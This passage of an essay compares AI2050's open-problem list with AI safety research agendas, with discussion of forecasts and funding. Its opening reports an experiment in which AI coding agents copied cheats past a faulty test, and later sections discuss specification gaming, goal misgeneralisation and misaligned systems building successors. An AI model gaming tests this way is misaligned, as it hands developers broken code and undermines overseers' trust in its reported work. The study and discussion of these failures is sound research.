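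Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early enough. After a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not mark the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% when it did.

Not all results fit this pattern. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and it never cheated. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 of them followed the rule. Copying may not explain all the cheating on the first problem. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, compared with none of those that saw an empty record.

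The study is also narrow despite its size. About 80% of the agents were gpt-5.6-luna, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so he learned more about how cheating spreads than about how often it starts. The ranking of models doesn't seem to be stable. A Claude model copied far more cheats than a GPT model in the tests by Hu and colleagues, while Vaid found the reverse with newer versions. His results show that cheating can spread quickly among some models, but finding out whether it does in a particular model would require testing that model.

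The example does less well on funding. In June, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a call for research on multi-agent safety, with Schmidt Sciences and the British research agency ARIA among its partners. The call is worth $10 million, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. In Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the funders ask for work on cascading failures and on attacks that spread between agents.

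They are mainly interested in agents that belong to many different owners, so a study of one company's team of agents might not qualify. But companies have their own reasons to pay for such a study, since agents that cheat give them broken code, and Meta has already supported one. A researcher could still make a good case for the question, but couldn't argue that nobody else would fund it.

The two sentences for this project could read as follows:

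If coding agents copy cheats that a reviewer has rejected, developers cannot stop a team of agents from cheating just by checking each agent's work. Finding this would advance Problem 3 by showing that agents that mostly follow the rules when working alone can still depart from people's goals when working together.

A research question is more promising when either answer would be useful. In this case, a negative answer would have given developers an easy safeguard.

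### Problem 10 and what philosophy can offer

Narrowing is harder for Problem 10, on what it means to be human. Leech and colleagues take five worries from the philosopher John Danaher. One is severance, the worry that if machines do everything useful, people's efforts will no longer make the world better. A researcher could narrow this to whether people still enjoy an activity once machines are better at it. The review cites chess as encouraging evidence. Computers have played better than people for 25 years, yet human chess has an audience many thousands of times larger than machine chess.

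That question could have been answered either way, but the answer provides little evidence about severance. Chess players were not making the world better by winning games, so they had no such contribution to lose. A nurse might feel differently about being superfluous. Even a survey of nurses would only show whether they find their lives meaningful, and a philosopher could still ask whether they are right.

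Tobias Rees, a 2023 Senior Fellow whose label is "Meaning", plans to write histories of concepts such as the human, agency, intelligence and work, and to study with engineers how AI changes them, according to AI2050's *Tobias Rees*. In his interview with AI2050, Rees argues that AI is a technical system that does things people thought only living beings could do, such as learning and acting on its own, so it fits neither of the categories people have inherited, living beings and machines.

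Rees thinks a philosopher can identify old concepts that no longer work. But he wants to work with engineers to find out what should replace them, because with AI "you cannot know the new unless you actually build it".

No experiment would settle whether Rees is right, but an argument could count against him. For example, the law has long let companies own property and make contracts, although they are neither human nor alive. If that idea of agency also fits AI systems, AI is less of a break with the past than he believes. Rees might reply that a company acts only through its people, while an AI system can do things that no person decided on. A philosophical project can pass the narrowing step if its author says which concept is supposed to fail, in which cases, and what would show that it still works.

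Philosophers may also have a stronger case on funding. The multi-agent call, for instance, excludes purely philosophical work.

### How the procedure goes wrong

Some questions fit almost any entry. "How can people trust teams of AI agents?" could go under Problem 2, 3, 7, 8 or 9. A question is still too broad if the two-sentence statement would be just as convincing with a different problem number.

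With other questions, no result would count against the researcher's view. Suppose someone tries to show that interacting agents create new risks. Any incident would support the claim, and a year without incidents could mean that the risks had not appeared yet. The researcher can catch this problem by writing down in advance what result would change their mind. If they can't think of one, they should go back to the narrowing step.

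The gap may also have closed. Someone who relied on Leech and colleagues in October 2026 might have proposed to test whether cheating can spread between agents, weeks after Hu and colleagues had shown that it can. A bibliography that stops well before the release of the models the researcher wants to test is a warning sign. Repeating the search just before submitting a proposal is worthwhile. If someone has answered the question by then, the researcher may still be able to save the project, because an answer to a broad question often leaves a narrower one open.

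## How the list compares with AI safety research agendas

AI safety researchers published lists of open problems before AI2050 did, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). Three newer agendas are more useful comparisons, and the one closest to the AI2050 list comes from Schmidt Sciences itself.

### Schmidt Sciences' own safety agenda

Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* sets out the philanthropy's priorities for technical research in 2026. It accompanied a call for proposals, so researchers could apply without the nomination that AI2050 requires. Schmidt Sciences offered two tiers of grants, one of up to $1 million and one of $1 million to more than $5 million, for projects lasting one to three years. It was most interested in ambitious proposals for the larger tier.

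The agenda has three aims:

1. Explain and forecast misalignment, including why models that have been through today's safety training still learn goals that fail under pressure or in new conditions.
2. Develop tests that predict how a system will behave in use, and remedies that change what a system learns as well as what it says.
3. Keep oversight of systems that outperform their human supervisors, and address the risks that arise when AI systems interact.

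Schmidt Sciences uses "goal" to mean whatever a system reliably steers towards in different situations, whether or not anything inside it resembles a plan.

Problem 3 on AI2050's list covers bad goals in three words: misspecification, drift and corruption. Schmidt Sciences is much more specific, asking when models exploit flaws in the objective their developers trained them on, and when they pursue an unintended goal that fits the objective during training but departs from it elsewhere. It also asks what signs would distinguish either failure from confusion or ordinary error.

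The first failure is specification gaming, like the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. The second is goal misgeneralisation. Suppose developers train a robot to take parcels to the loading bay, in warehouses where the bay always has a green door. The robot might learn to take parcels to green doors instead, and its training scores would still be perfect. Rewriting the objective would not help, because the objective was already right, but training the robot in more varied warehouses might. A researcher who cites "goal misspecification" under Problem 3 could easily miss this second failure.

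Another question from Schmidt Sciences is how to estimate the probability of a serious failure that may never appear in a finite set of tests, and how to describe the uncertainty so that people can still make good decisions. Roger Grosse's AI2050 project addresses the estimation part. A third question is how specification gaming and similar failures show up among several agents, and when interaction makes one agent's misalignment worse or better. The experiments on cheating between coding agents answer part of this question. The nearest match on AI2050's list is the phrase "multi-agent systems".

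The two documents also divide the subject differently. Work on better tests could go under Problem 2 or Problem 3 on the AI2050 list, whereas Schmidt Sciences puts all of it under its second aim.

But the agenda covers much less of Problem 2 than of Problem 3. Schmidt Sciences excludes work on watermarking and content authenticity, research on fairness and bias that isn't tied to the agenda's questions, and most work on safeguards such as filters. It also excludes projects solely about interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), for which it has a separate programme. Juan Carlos Perdomo's AI2050 project on allocating public resources fairly would probably have been ineligible. These exclusions apply to one call for proposals, so they don't show that Schmidt Sciences considers these subjects unimportant.

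### Two agendas from outside

The Singapore Consensus came out of two international meetings. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) combined proposals from the International AI Safety Report with 13 other frameworks, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) updated it with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

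The AI safety research agendas group research into four areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling systems after release, and making society more resilient to failures and misuse. Resilience became a separate area in 2026, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough.

Bengio and colleagues also sort their priorities by policy area, such as cyber attacks, biological weapons and mental health, and for some areas they say what is holding progress back. AI2050's list has nothing comparable. For child safety, Bengio and colleagues judge the science comparatively mature and see the main obstacles as a lack of common standards, limited adoption, and safeguards that users can easily remove. For someone choosing a project, this suggests that developing another detection method may matter less than getting companies to use existing ones.

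The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project, an international research fund, in July 2025. The project aims to prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and to design systems that do not attempt them. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* divides the work into 11 areas, many of them academic disciplines such as cryptography and cognitive science.

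The questions in the safety agendas are often detailed enough to start work on. For example, UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* starts from a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll about an employer who does not know everything a worker might do. In his model, the best contract is linear, meaning that pay rises by a fixed amount for each extra unit of output. The result assumes that the worker cannot severely harm the employer, for example through sabotage. UK AISI asks what arrangement would be best for an AI agent that can cause such harm, given that making the agent safer may also make it less useful.

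The Alignment Project focuses on areas that its organisers think the AI safety community underrates. Fewer people may be working on these topics, but their selection depends more on one team's judgement. The Singapore Consensus collects what many experts agree on, so its topics are more likely to be ones most experts consider important, but also more likely to be crowded.

None of these documents is fully independent of AI2050. Stuart Russell, an AI2050 fellow, is on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, and two other fellows, Adam Gleave and Dan Hendrycks, contributed to it. Schmidt Sciences is one of the Alignment Project's backers. A topic may appear in all of these documents partly because some of the same people were involved.

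| | AI2050's list | Science of Trustworthy AI | Singapore Consensus (2026) | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI and society, from technical research to human purpose | Technical research on trustworthy AI | Technical safety of general-purpose AI | Technical and theoretical work on alignment and control |
| Level of detail | One sentence and some examples per problem | Specific questions with references | Research directions with recent developments | Specific subproblems, often with reasons and reading |
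| Ranked priorities | No | No | Some marked as critical or urgent, but no overall order | No |
| Failures to prevent | Harmful AI, but also missed benefits, exclusion and reckless competition | Misaligned goals, misleading tests, loss of oversight, failures among agents | Misuse, malfunctions and loss of control | Misaligned AI that endangers collective security |
| Time horizon | 2050 | Priorities for 2026; projects of one to three years | Developments of the past year and risks expected within months or years | No date; methods should still work on more capable systems |
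| Is more capable AI part of the task? | Yes, up to AGI | No | No | No |

### Should more capable AI be a goal?

The biggest difference is in the last row of the table. Under Problem 1, researchers would work towards AGI, which many safety researchers think would increase the danger. UK AISI's alignment team says that no known technical safeguards are reliable past AGI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies are not on track to align an AI system that could replace their best researchers. If misaligned, such a system could build its own successors.

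The list addresses this in the heading above Problem 1, which sets the goal of AI that is also safe and earns public trust. The heading describes the desired result but not the order of the work. A researcher could make great progress on Problem 1 while no one made progress on Problems 2 and 3, and Manyika does not say that work on capabilities should then wait.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, makes a better case for combining the two. In a September 2026 note, he argues that greater capability need not harm safety, as long as people can still intervene at enough points and invest enough in understanding and controlling AI. He thinks this could stop being true if AI systems improved themselves in a closed loop without people, and that regulating that loop would be better than limiting computing power.

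Narayanan's distinction could help to sort projects under Problem 1, although his argument is not about AI2050. Manyika's example of "novel scientific conjectures/theories" covers both systems that propose new theories in chemistry and systems that propose better ways to train AI. The first kind leaves people in charge of how AI develops, while the second could help AI to develop without them in charge.

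Research under an agenda that leaves out capabilities can still advance them. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a project by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who want to make the results of AI training more predictable. With the same alignment grant, they will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance, which would help make AI more capable.

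The amount of money already going into AI is an argument both for and against working on Problem 1. According to Bengio and colleagues, investment in AI this year is on track to exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy. AI2050's budget is tiny by comparison, so its grants probably won't bring AGI much closer, though a single good idea could be an exception. But with so much investment elsewhere, most capabilities research doesn't need AI2050's help. Alignment research is more likely to be short of money. UK AISI received more than 800 applications in the Alignment Project's first round and funded 60, although some of the others may have been weak.

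These points favour a narrow reading of Problem 1, in which AI2050 would fund approaches that companies neglect and that could make AI safer as well as more capable. Russell's attempt to build general AI that people can inspect would qualify. This reading is a suggestion for applying the list, and Manyika's wording allows a much broader one.

### Is 2050 too far away?

A programme that looks ahead to 2050 could encourage researchers to take their time over problems that are about to become urgent. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial, deliberate slowdown. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually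 all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the author with the shortest timeline had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

Their main reason for the change was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

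In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes what follows from this. He largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but came to think people were reading too much into them. He mainly argues that faster AI research is evidence only about AI research. Becoming an expert in every other field may require data that AI systems cannot get inside a laboratory.

Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain some of the acceleration. He doubts the speed-ups its staff report, too. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer to lose 98% of its researchers rather than its best models. Answers from OpenAI's researchers to a similar question imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. These are good reasons to doubt the size of AI's contribution, but they don't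 rule out that AI will soon do most AI research.

*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports a much later forecast from a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), whose median date for AGI was 2050. The panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. But the survey ended in May, months before METR's report. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that both superforecasters and AI experts had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. That is a reason to give the panel's date less weight, though not to adopt the earliest forecast available.

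The list can allow for AGI arriving before 2050. Its thought experiment involves looking back from that year, but Manyika does not predict that AGI will take that long. He names AGI in Problems 1, 3 and 8, and Problem 8 also covers race conditions. If AGI arrived in 2027, these entries would still describe much of what people had to get right.

The list does not indicate that some problems may need solving much sooner than others. AI2050's newest awards last three years, so a fellow who started in 2026 would finish in about 2029. If Lifland and colleagues are right, developers would need results on Problem 3 well before then. A cautious researcher could plan for something usable in the first year and more ambitious results later. The later work could still be useful, since even these forecasters give a 35–65% chance that AI will not outperform top experts at nearly everything before 2028.

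A longer horizon may suit the social problems better. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, although jobs will change radically and people will have to adapt. If so, research on the economy (Problem 5) and institutions (Problem 9) could remain useful for decades after AGI arrives.

### What should come first?

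Manyika's AI2050 list does not rank its ten problems, so a researcher cannot tell from it where to start. The ownership of creative content, for example, has the same standing as catastrophic risk. Bengio and colleagues do not discuss AI2050, but they argue that it matters that experts agree on where research effort should go, because AI's capabilities and use are growing faster than people's ability to measure and manage the risks.

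None of the other agendas has a full ranking either. The Alignment Project warns readers not to treat its more detailed areas as more important, because the detail mostly reflects what its teams and their collaborators have worked on. But the lack of a ranking matters less for these agendas because they are narrower. A question picked at random from the Alignment Project would still be about misaligned AI, while one picked from AI2050's list might be about autonomous weapons or the uses of leisure.

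One defense of the list's breadth is that it attracts people whom technical agendas leave out, such as economists, lawyers and philosophers. Manyika calls the problems multidisciplinary but does not give this as a reason for leaving them unranked.

The reply is less convincing for economists, because the Alignment Project funds two of them, Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. One of their topics is whether designers can shape a system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and forgets.

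Compared with the safety agendas, AI2050's list adds new subjects more than new disciplines. Bergemann and Morris are using economics to work on alignment, but David Autor's question about what it means for technology to augment workers would not fit the Alignment Project's goals. Jeffrey Ding's research on international rivalry and safety would probably fall outside both the Schmidt Sciences agenda and the Singapore Consensus, which exclude policy research.

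Manyika could keep all ten problems and still say which are most urgent. One possible ranking, which is not his, would start with the work that people cannot do after a catastrophe. Problem 3 and the parts of Problem 8 about AGI would then come before most of the rest. But a general ranking would not settle what each person should work on. An economist who studies wages may contribute more to Problem 5 than to Problem 3, even if Problem 3 is more urgent.

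### Which document suits which reader

*The Science of Trustworthy AI* is the better starting point for a machine-learning researcher looking for a question, because it has already narrowed its topics much of the way to specific questions. Theorists, economists and cognitive scientists who are new to AI safety will probably get further with UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, because it explains why the problems matter and suggests what to read. It says that applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, but researchers can still use its questions.

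The Singapore Consensus is most useful to funders and officials who want to know what experts recommend for countering a particular threat. AI2050's list is the best starting point for people whose subjects the other three leave out, such as labour economists, international lawyers and political philosophers. Technical researchers nominated for AI2050 may need one of the agendas to find a precise question and the list to explain what answering it would do for society.
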